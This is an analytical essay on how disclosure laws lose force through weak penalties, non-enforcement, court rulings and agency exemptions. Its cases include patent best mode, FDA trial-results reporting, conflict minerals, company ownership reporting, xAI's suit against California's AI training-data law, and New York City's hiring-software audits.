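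In *The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode* (2012), the same two scholars add that keeping the duty without the penalty could be worse for American inventors than abolishing the duty. They expect US patent lawyers to keep disclosing best modes because they learned to in training, their templates have a section for it, and they promised to obey the patent office's rules when they got their licences. Foreign applicants never had these habits and have little reason to acquire them now that the penalty is gone.

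If so, foreign companies could keep their best versions as trade secrets or patent them later, and build up several patents around one invention. Having several patents makes their position harder to attack. If a court has a 40% chance of striking down any one patent, an owner with one patent has a 60% chance of keeping some protection, and an owner with three has about a 94% chance, assuming the outcomes are independent. Competitors would find it harder to enter the market, and consumers might pay more.

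The argument depends on American lawyers keeping their habit of disclosing even when stopping would help their clients. Hricik's report suggests that some clients are already pushing back. If American applicants also stop disclosing, the disadvantage Petherbridge and Rantanen describe would disappear, but the public would lose information from both groups. Their essay, written the year after the reform, is a prediction and has no data on what either group did.

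### A loophole for foreign filings

Wegner thinks section 15 may have left some foreign applicants worse off than Americans for a different reason. Section 119(a), which lets inventors claim the date of an earlier foreign filing, has never mentioned best mode. The courts had read a best mode requirement into it so that foreign and US filings would meet the same standard. Congress removed the requirement from sections 119(e) and 120, which cover earlier US filings, but did not change section 119(a).

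On Wegner's reading, the old court decisions might therefore still bind foreign applicants. Suppose a chemist in Lyon files a French application in March without mentioning 84°C, a rival publishes the same reaction in September, and the chemist files in the United States the following February. If she loses the March date, the rival's article counts against her and she may lose the patent. An American who filed a US provisional application that March could also leave out the temperature and still keep the date.

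Several people who know the act well disagree with him. Armitage and Joe Matal, a congressional staff member who worked on the bill, argue that the courts had only wanted to treat all earlier filings alike, so now that US filings are exempt, foreign ones are too. Petherbridge and Rantanen reach the same conclusion from the text, because section 119(a) gives a foreign application the same effect as one filed in the United States.

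Wegner replies that Armitage and Matal gave their explanations after Congress had voted, and courts give such accounts little weight. That is a fair objection to their testimony, but it does not answer the argument from the text. Before the final vote, in September 2011, Senator Jon Kyl also told the Senate that section 15 ruled out best mode as a basis for holding a claim invalid, though he did not mention foreign filings. The exemption looks like the better reading. But when Wegner wrote in 2016, the Federal Circuit had not decided the question, and a foreign company with a valuable patent might rather disclose its best mode in its home filing than pay for the test case.

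Wegner and Vacca otherwise largely agree, and both want Congress to repeal the duty. Wegner drafted a one-page bill, the Best Mode Clarification Act of 2017, that would have deleted the best mode clause from section 112 and the related exceptions that section 15 had added. The clause remains in section 112. The USPTO revised parts of its best mode guidance in July 2022, and in the version it posted in March 2026, it still tells examiners that applicants must disclose the best mode.

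## Clinical trial results and fines that were not imposed

Congress removed the penalty for hiding a best mode, but it added one for withholding clinical trial results. In 2026 a sponsor that withheld results could be fined up to $15,107 a day. Yet the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the duty, had listed no fines by July 2026. Secrecy doesn't explain this, because anyone can look up a trial in a public registry and see whether its results are there.

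### Why unreported trials distort medicine

Doctors judge a drug by the trials they can see. Suppose a company tests an antidepressant in six trials of equal size. In two trials, the drug raises the recovery rate by 12 percentage points over a placebo, and in the other four it makes no difference. The average benefit is 4 points, but if the company publishes only the two good trials, doctors will think it is 12, even though every published number is true.

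Drug companies have withheld evidence that their products could harm patients. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, describe a $2.5 million lawsuit that GlaxoSmithKline settled in 2004 over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that a class of painkillers raised the risk of heart disease. One of those painkillers, Vioxx, left the market because of that risk.

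### The duty and its penalty

Section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of certain trials to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, and later to post a summary of the results there. A sponsor is the company, university or agency responsible for the trial. The duty covers trials that give people a treatment to test a drug, biological product or medical device that the FDA regulates. It exempts phase 1 trials, which are small early tests of safety and dose, and feasibility studies of devices. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, wrote in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that less than 15% of registered trials appear to be covered.

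Results are due one year after the "primary completion date", when the last participant makes the final visit for the trial's main measurement. This deadline applies even if the drug failed or a journal has already published the findings. Sponsors can get extra time in some cases, mainly when the FDA has not yet approved the product.

The Department of Health and Human Services issued the detailed rule in 2016, almost six years after its legal deadline, as a judge pointed out in a ruling quoted in Xconomy's *Court Rules More Trial Data Must Be Posted*. The rule took effect in January 2017 and made it much clearer which trials the law covers.

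Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) describes how the FDA planned to use its power to fine. The agency first sends a preliminary notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem. If the results are still missing, it publishes a formal notice of noncompliance and allows another 30 days. It considers a fine only after that period, of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding plus up to $10,000 for each further day.

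Inflation has since raised these amounts. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (2026) reports a 2026 rate of $15,107 a day. At that rate, a year of daily fines over one trial could total about $5.5 million. But the daily fine starts only 30 days after a formal notice, so a sponsor whose results are five years late owes no daily fine if the FDA never sent a notice.

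### How many sponsors report

The most thorough study of compliance is DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, published in *The Lancet* in 2020. They downloaded the entire registry, 316,342 trials as of September 2019, and wrote software that applied the 2017 rule's criteria to each record. They excluded trials that had permission to report late and those whose status they could not establish, which left 4,209 trials with results due.

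| Status in September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not reported | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The share of trials reported on time stopped rising in July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. The odds were nearly 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest.

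These differences suggest that much of the lateness comes from disorganisation. A large drug company has a department for regulatory paperwork, while a hospital researcher running a single trial may have nobody to help. But company trials that missed the deadline were more likely than others to stay unreported, as one would expect if some companies were deliberately withholding results. The study did not assess whether the missing results were unfavourable, so it cannot show how common deliberate withholding was.

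Reporting seems to have improved since then. George Tidmarsh's *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, written when he headed the FDA's drug centre, cites a 2025 study he co-authored that found higher reporting rates after the 2017 rule, particularly among trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement had no results in the registry. That is lower than the 36.2% in the *Lancet* study, but the two counts used different methods. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the FDA did not specify the period its figure covers.

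### Four billion dollars in possible fines

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. They found no record that the FDA had imposed any fine or taken any other enforcement action under the 2017 rule.

The $4 billion figure is an upper limit. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains the method behind such estimates, which assumes that the FDA notifies every sponsor the day after it misses the deadline and that the daily fine starts 30 days later. In practice, many sponsors would post their results as soon as they got a notice and owe no daily fine. The estimate is better read as a measure of how long sponsors left results unreported without receiving a notice from the FDA.

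### How enforcement began

In February 2020 a federal court broadened the duty without making it easier to enforce. The journalist Charles Seife had sued the government after trying to get information about a trial of eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy. The 2016 rule exempted trials that ended before the rule took effect if the FDA approved the product only after the trial was over. The judge struck down this exemption, holding that the 2007 act plainly required results from these trials too, according to FDA Law Blog's *Court Determines That Decades Worth of Missing Data Must Be Published* (2020).

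Seife's side had also complained that the FDA and NIH were failing to enforce the law, but the court left enforcement to the FDA's discretion. *The Lost Decade* (2021), a medical journal article on the ruling, warned that it would have limited practical effect unless the government took steps to enforce it.

The FDA sent its first formal notice to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. The notice concerned a trial, begun in 2012, of an abandoned cancer drug. The FDA sent a second notice to Accuitis in July. Jerry Chapman, reporting a talk by the head of compliance at the FDA's drug centre, writes that both companies then submitted their results promptly.

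By July 2026, the official list of notices in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* had only eight recipients, two of them individual doctors, and listed no fines. According to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026), the agency sent two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

| Step | What the sponsor faces | How often the FDA has used it |
|---|---|---|
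| Preliminary notice | 30 days to correct the problem | 232 times in 13 years, to April 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | Public notice and another 30 days | About ten times since April 2021 |
| Fine | Up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day, before inflation | Never, as of July 2026 |

The count of preliminary notices comes from Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*. On March 30, 2026, the FDA also sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. The messages concerned more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or had not finished the registry's quality checks. Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", though the agency's count of trials covers missing results of every kind.

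### What a warning letter achieves

Sponsors who get a notice from the FDA usually comply. Califf reported in December 2023 that more than 90% of over 100 preliminary notices had led sponsors to fix the problem, and that the FDA had resolved all five of its formal notices. An earlier study used freedom of information law to obtain the 58 preliminary notices the FDA sent between 2013 and April 2021. Sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit their results, according to *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

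Some of these sponsors might have reported without a letter, since 964 of the trials in the *Lancet* study reported late and the FDA had written to very few sponsors. The FDA also chose whom to write to, so the recipients may not be typical. Still, when results arrived three weeks after a letter, often years after they were due, the letter was probably the reason. A reminder may have been enough for sponsors that had forgotten, while the possibility of a fine of thousands of dollars a day may have mattered to those that were stalling, even though the FDA had never imposed one.

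The letters do much less to make other sponsors report on time. Between April 2021 and April 2026 the FDA sent about 35 preliminary notices a year. At that rate it would need about 85 years to send one for each of 3,000 trials. A company with an embarrassing result can wait, knowing that a letter is unlikely and that if one comes, it can post the result within 30 days and pay no fine. The expected fine for being late in the deterrence inequality is therefore zero even if the FDA catches every late sponsor, because the agency in effect punishes only those who ignore two warnings.

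More letters would therefore bring in more results, but they would not give sponsors a financial reason to meet the original deadline. To create one, the FDA would have to fine some sponsors for the delay itself, or at least stop treating late submission as fully correcting the violation.

### A public list of late sponsors

Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argued for public audits of which trials had not reported. In February 2018, just as the first results fell due under the new rule, Goldacre's group at Oxford launched such an audit, a website that names each overdue trial and its sponsor, ranks sponsors by their record and calculates the fines the FDA could have sought. RAPS (2018) reported that the campaign group AllTrials wrote to the FDA at the time, complaining that it had not issued "a single fine".

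The site downloads data from the registry and infers which trials are covered, because the registry does not publish its own determination. It allows an extra 30 days before it calls a trial overdue, in case results are still being processed. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study using data from October 2020, reports that the tracker did not include the older trials that the *Seife* ruling had brought back under the duty.

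There is little evidence that the tracker changed sponsors' behaviour. The share of trials reported on time levelled off five months after the launch, so publicity alone did not produce steady improvement in the first year and a half. Direct pressure on particular institutions may work better. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, reports that universities improved their reporting after a 2019 public report and outreach to them. But the group campaigns for such pressure, and its finding does not separate the effect of being named from the effect of being offered help.

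In 2023, UAEM petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year, fine sponsors who still refused to comply, and publish its letters. The agency refused the first two requests but agreed to the third. In December 2023 it posted all its past preliminary notices and promised to add new ones every quarter. Until then, a sponsor that answered a preliminary notice could expect the notice to stay out of public view.

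### The FDA's reasons

The FDA (2024) defended its approach in its reply to the petition, saying that its staff have limited time and that work on trial reporting competes with other tasks, such as reviewing inspection reports. Software can flag a trial that looks late but can't reliably determine whether the law covers the trial, so staff have to check confidential documents by hand. To impose a fine, the agency must gather evidence, find witnesses and prove the violation. The sponsor can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and appeal the decision, first to a departmental board, then to a federal court. The FDA said it would rather get the results than litigate, and that it considers its letters effective.

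This explains why the FDA cannot fine thousands of sponsors at once, but it is a weaker explanation for never fining anyone. By the time the FDA issues a formal notice, its staff have already checked that the law covers the trial and that the results are missing, which is most of what they would have to prove. Their task is also easier because, as DeVito and colleagues point out, sponsors are responsible for keeping their registry entries accurate and can be liable on the basis of those entries even when they are out of date. The FDA's best defence is that sponsors that received a formal notice have generally complied, at least in the cases it had resolved by the end of 2023.

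The agency also argued that the problem was smaller than critics claimed, because more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few violations. Two years later, its own analysis found that almost 30% of likely covered trials were missing results, which suggests that the inspections were a poor guide to compliance among sponsors as a whole.

The FDA may also have less reason to press for results than the people who need them. It says that companies seeking approval for a product give it far more data than the registry's summaries contain. Doctors and outside researchers don't get all of that data, but they cannot impose fines. The FDA told the petitioners that whether to pursue a penalty was in its "absolute discretion". In patent cases before 2011, by contrast, a company that stood to gain from exposing a hidden best mode could itself raise the issue in court.

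NIH can separately enforce the reporting rules by withholding grant money. A federal audit in August 2022 found that it had not ensured that all the trials it funded met those rules. NIH has since sent more than 300 letters about possible violations to grantee institutions, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of academic centres. A credible threat to withhold grants could matter more to a university that depends on them than a fine the FDA has never imposed.

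## Disclosure rules cut back by courts and agencies

The FDA kept its reporting rule intact but fined nobody for breaking it. Courts and agencies can also remove much of a rule's content without any change to the statute behind it. A court struck down part of a rule on minerals from central Africa, and the Treasury exempted nearly everyone from a rule on disclosing who owns companies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now asking the courts to block a California law on training data.

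### Tracing minerals to a war zone

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have long raised money from local mines. In the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, Congress tried to reduce that income through disclosure. Section 1502 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, to make manufacturers report on their use of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from Congo and the nine countries around it.

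Under the rule that the SEC adopted in August 2012, a company goes through up to three steps each year:

1. It decides whether any of the four metals is necessary to a product that it makes or hires others to make.
2. If so, it makes a reasonable inquiry into the country of origin, usually by questioning its suppliers, and files the result with the SEC.
3. If it has reason to believe that the metal may come from the region, and not from scrap, it investigates the supply chain and files a longer report. The original rule also required an independent audit and a description of any product not found to be "DRC conflict free".

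A headphone maker probably doesn't know where its tantalum comes from, whereas inventors know their best mode and sponsors have their trial results. The headphone maker buys circuit boards from an assembler, which buys capacitors from a component maker, which buys tantalum powder from a processor, which may have mixed ore from several mines. It has a contract only with the assembler but depends on every supplier in the chain to answer truthfully.

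### Three tests for compelled speech

The National Association of Manufacturers and two other business groups challenged the rule, partly on free-speech grounds. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The strictness of that limit depends on which of three tests a court applies.

| Test | Where courts tend to apply it | What the government must show |
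|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about goods or services on offer | The disclosure is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The disclosure directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

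Commercial speech, in its narrowest sense, is speech that proposes a sale. Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The advertisement did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and in 1985 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. Governments usually win under *Zauderer* and lose under strict scrutiny, so the two sides spend much of their effort arguing over which test applies.

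In April 2014 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of the minerals rule, including the duty to investigate. It struck down only the requirement to say that a product had not been found conflict free, which Judge Raymond Randolph said would make a company "confess blood on its hands". The headphone maker could still have to report that its tantalum came from Congo, but it would not have to use a phrase that shoppers might read as an admission that it had funded a war, when it had only failed to trace the ore.

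Three months later the full D.C. Circuit ruled, in a case about meat labels, that *Zauderer* applies to more than disclosures that prevent deception. This undercut the earlier reasoning, so the same three judges reconsidered the case, and in August 2015 they ruled for the manufacturers again, two to one. The majority limited *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels. It also said the requirement would fail even under *Zauderer*, because the government could only speculate that the disclosure would reduce violence and because "conflict free" conveyed a moral judgment that a company might dispute. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, arguing that the phrase was factual because the law defined it and companies could add their own explanation.

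### From a phrase to a whole step

SEC staff went further than the court. In 2014 they said a company needed an audit only if it chose to call a product conflict free, and few companies did. In April 2017 they announced that they would not recommend enforcement against a company that skipped the third step. Michael Piwowar, the acting chairman, reasoned that the investigation mainly served to support the statement that the court had struck down. But the court had left the duty to investigate in place and the SEC did not amend its rule, so companies were still legally required to investigate even though staff would not recommend enforcement.

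The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined samples of the filings. Its estimates cover the second step, the inquiry into the country of origin.

| Year of filing | Companies that filed | Share that could say whether the minerals came from the region |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 30% |
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 49% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | 53% |
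| 2018 | 1,117 | 56% |

Most of the improvement came in the second year, and more than four in ten companies still could not answer the question in 2018. A larger penalty would not have helped a headphone maker answer it when its suppliers didn't know either.

Companies kept reporting after the 2017 announcement, and the GAO described the 2018 filings as similar in number and content to those of the previous two years. Companies had already built their tracing systems, some customers wanted the information, and a later SEC could withdraw the staff's promise. But the disclosures may not have achieved their purpose. In 2024 the GAO reported finding no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo.

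### The Treasury's exemption for American companies

In many US states, people can set up a company without telling the state who owns it, which makes American shell companies useful for hiding money. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small companies to give the Treasury the names, birth dates and addresses of their real owners. Anyone who held at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it counted as an owner. The information went into a confidential database, mainly for law enforcement. A wilful breach could bring a fine of $500 a day, before adjustment for inflation, and up to two years in prison.

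The duty took effect in January 2024. Business groups sued, and a series of court orders suspended and revived it the following winter. By late February 2025 no nationwide order blocked it. On March 2 the Treasury announced that it would not penalise American citizens or domestic companies, and on March 21 its financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, but no longer had to name American owners.

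FinCEN originally expected about 32.6 million companies to report in the first year. Under the interim rule, it expected an average of about 12,000 a year, so the exemption removed more than 99.9% of them. Foreign owners who want to stay anonymous can also easily avoid the duty by forming a Delaware company, which counts as domestic, instead of registering a foreign one.

The Treasury did this under a power in the act itself. Congress had listed 23 exemptions and let the Treasury Secretary add others where reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to law enforcement and national security agencies. Congress presumably had narrow categories in mind, since it passed the act to address domestic shell companies. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the act as constitutional. At the start of 2026, the act was still law, but almost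 no company had to report under it. A later Treasury could reverse the exemption without going back to Congress, but the ownership details it had not collected in the meantime would be out of date or hard to recover.

### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, according to the court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). These include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's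 AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the law has no enforcement provision, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a brief summary the next day that it said revealed no trade secrets. According to PPC Land (2026), California argued that the company had no standing to sue, but would not rule out enforcing the law against it. Judge Jesus Bernal let the case proceed for that reason. On March 4, 2026, he refused to block the law while the case continues.

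xAI's property argument starts from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. A trade secret can be property, and publishing it destroys its value. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI describes its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". For example, a rival that learned xAI had licensed a little-known archive of engineering manuals could license the archive too.

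Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not identified one. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. xAI may be able to fix this, since courts can keep sensitive evidence sealed. It might then have a reasonable claim about some details, though hardly about whether its data includes any copyrighted work.

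xAI also argues that the law forces it to speak and should face strict scrutiny. California's reply, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), is that facts which help people choose between AI products are "classic commercial speech". Bernal largely agreed with the state. A consumer might want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical or scientific data before relying on it, he reasoned, and there is nothing political about that. He applied *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

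Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but not the likelihood it needed to block the law. Further evidence might show that such general summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law demands more than it needs to. He also rejected, for now, xAI's claim that the law is too vague, noting that the company used "dataset", a word it called unclear, without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

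xAI appealed, and on November 18, 2026, it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse him. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* California's supporters want a more lenient test than the one Bernal used. One of them, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), compares the summary to an ingredient label and argues that it easily passes *Zauderer*. The comparison fits a question such as whether the data contains personal information. It fits less well where the summary is so general that a buyer learns almost nothing from it.

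### The social media precedent

xAI's most useful precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against another California transparency law. AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each. A company that left out or misrepresented required information faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

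The trial judge had upheld the reporting requirement under *Zauderer*, reasoning that a company was only describing policies it already had. The Ninth Circuit held instead that the reports on these categories were not commercial speech and that requiring them would probably fail strict scrutiny. Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) highlights the court's point that writing a company's beliefs into a policy does not turn them into commercial speech. The court also suggested a narrower law that would require a company to say whether it moderated certain categories, but not to define them.

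The ruling left other parts of AB 587 alone. X's appeal did not challenge the duty to post its terms of service. The court did not decide whether the state could make companies describe their enforcement methods, such as how they use automated systems or respond to complaints, without reference to particular categories of content.

AB 2013 is easier to defend because it requires developers to describe what a dataset contains, which they can do without taking a position on what counts as racism. xAI says the law's real purpose is to change the views its models express by exposing "biases" in their data. But Bernal traced that language to a labour federation that had supported the bill, and found nothing like it in the statute.

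### Reports to the state and guesses about the future

Two later Ninth Circuit rulings help show which disclosure rules courts will uphold. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), the court upheld an Oregon law on drugs that cost at least $100 a month and had risen in price by 10% or more in a year. Manufacturers had to report their costs and profits to the state and explain the increase. The court classed these reports as commercial speech because they concerned products on the market, and it applied intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, arguing that a company's explanation of its pricing strategy is not commercial speech.

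The majority in *Stolfi* also saw good reasons to be more lenient when a company reports to a government agency instead of the public. Tax returns and reports of chemical spills would otherwise need elaborate constitutional defences. Bernal put AB 2013 among the rules that get less leniency, because developers post the summaries on their own websites. A legislature could avoid this by having developers file with an agency that then publishes the information, an approach the Supreme Court suggested for charity fundraisers in 1988. But filing with the state does not guarantee leniency. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to confidential reports in which online businesses had to assess how their services might harm children.

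In *Stolfi*, the court also ruled against the drug companies on trade secrets. Oregon publishes what the companies report but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By the end of 2023, manufacturers had made more than 10,500 trade secret claims, and the state had never published any of the information claimed. This made the law look less like a seizure of property, but it also let companies keep information from the public by labelling it a trade secret.

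The second ruling came on November 9, 2026, while the xAI appeal was pending. As Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, reported, business groups had challenged two state laws of 2023 that require large companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions and climate-related financial risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the court divided them:

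| What companies had to disclose | Test | Result for now |
|---|---|---|
| Their own emissions and those from energy they buy | Intermediate scrutiny | California may enforce it |
| Emissions of suppliers, customers and others | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-related risks to their business | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |

Suppliers' emissions pose the same difficulty as the headphone maker's tantalum, because a company must either collect the figures from others or estimate them. The court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the requirement. The risk reports failed because the court saw them as requiring opinions on a politically contested subject. Companies had to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and judge how climate change should affect their plans. Neither result is final, because the court decided only what was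 likely to happen at trial.

The Supreme Court may soon change the tests. The drug companies have asked it to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. The questions listed in SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* cover compelled reports and trade secrets, the two main issues in xAI's case. In a brief supporting the drug companies, xAI (2026) argued that the Ninth Circuit's approach has "no limiting principle". On June 22 the justices asked for the federal government's views. According to *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026), the Court goes on to hear 70–75% of such cases. Morgan works for a group that opposes the Oregon law, but the request is still a sign of the Court's interest.

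A broad ruling for either xAI or the drug companies could affect disclosure rules well beyond those on training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some lawyers worry such a ruling could undermine the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, though opponents of xAI's suit think the company will probably lose. A federal law that overrode the state ones would face the same tests, because the First Amendment also binds Congress. Even an unsuccessful challenge can weaken a law if a court suspends it, because the expected fine is zero while the suspension lasts.

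### Which AI disclosures look safest

Based on the rulings so far, a state has the strongest legal position when it requires a developer to disclose facts about its own products and conduct. The computing power used to train a model and the date of a security breach are facts of this kind, much like a factory's emissions. A company can look them up and report them without endorsing anyone's view of AI. Test results also qualify if the law requires the developer to report what it tested and what happened.

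Requiring a forecast is much riskier. Suppose a state requires a developer to estimate the chance that its model will help someone cause mass deaths. That estimate would be a prediction on a disputed subject, much like those in the climate-risk reports. The state could instead ask which tests the developer ran for that danger, what score would make it delay a release, and whether the model reached that score. The answers would give regulators most of the information they need, and an investigator could later check them against the company's records.

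Frontier AI frameworks, the published documents in which developers say how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, fall between the two. A description of the company's procedures is close to what AB 587 required in the part that the Ninth Circuit left undecided. But a framework also includes judgments about which risks are serious, in categories chosen by the legislature, and a developer could cite *X Corp.* against that part. A state can reduce the danger of such a challenge by letting developers define their own risk thresholds, but this makes companies somewhat harder to compare.

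Internal use raises a harder question, because a model that nobody outside the company can buy is hard to fit into a rule about informing consumers. The emissions ruling helps the states, since the court accepted that investors need facts about a company's operations as well as its products. The states could also argue that no milder measure would work. In the climate case, the court suggested that California could estimate suppliers' emissions itself, but a state has no comparable way to estimate what a developer's unreleased models are doing.

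## New York City's audits of hiring software

Congress ordered the rules on minerals and company ownership, and courts and agencies later narrowed them. Under New York City's law on hiring software, employers do much of the narrowing themselves, because each one judges whether the law applies to it.

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. Such software can put one sex or race at a disadvantage without anyone intending it, for example by learning from a company's past choices. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, made New York the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software of this kind. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 5, 2023. As DCWP explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use a covered tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless:

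- an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias by sex and race within the past year
- the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website
- the employer has told candidates that it will use the tool

An audit compares how often the tool advances people from different groups. Suppose a résumé screener passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. Dividing 35 by 50 gives an "impact ratio" of 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look further for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes the 0.7 has complied with it, though anti-discrimination laws still apply. Publishing the ratios was meant to let applicants avoid employers with biased tools, which would push employers to buy fairer ones.

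DCWP can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Applicants cannot sue under the law themselves.

### How an employer can decide that it is exempt

The New York City Administrative Code (2021) covers only software that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) limit this phrase to cases where an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

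Three employers could therefore use the same résumé screener and have different duties:

| Employer | Weight of software score | Weight of recruiter's rating | Weight of written test | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes, because the score counts most |
| B | 33% | 34% | 33% | No, unless the score can overrule the rest |
| C | 20% | 50% | 30% | Yes, if a low score rules out an applicant the recruiter liked |

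Employer A could adopt B's weights and stop commissioning audits, even though the screener would still score women exactly as before. Applicants don't see the weights. Many employers may not have set any, and a recruiter who glances at a score before reading a résumé may not know how much the score affected the decision.

The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS (*Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*). The law firm Goldberg Segalla reads the final version as leaving out employers that rely mainly on human decision makers (*As Artificial Intelligence Becomes More Self-Regulated on Federal Level*). Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who writes about hiring software, told Columbia News Service that many employers treat any human involvement as an exemption (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers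 to Step Back*). That is wrong under DCWP's rules, because a score can outweigh everything else even when a person makes the final choice. But the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's conclusion that it is exempt.

### The search for posted audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers were complying. They listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added leading internship providers, removed those far from New York and drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked what the students found and then emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

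| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

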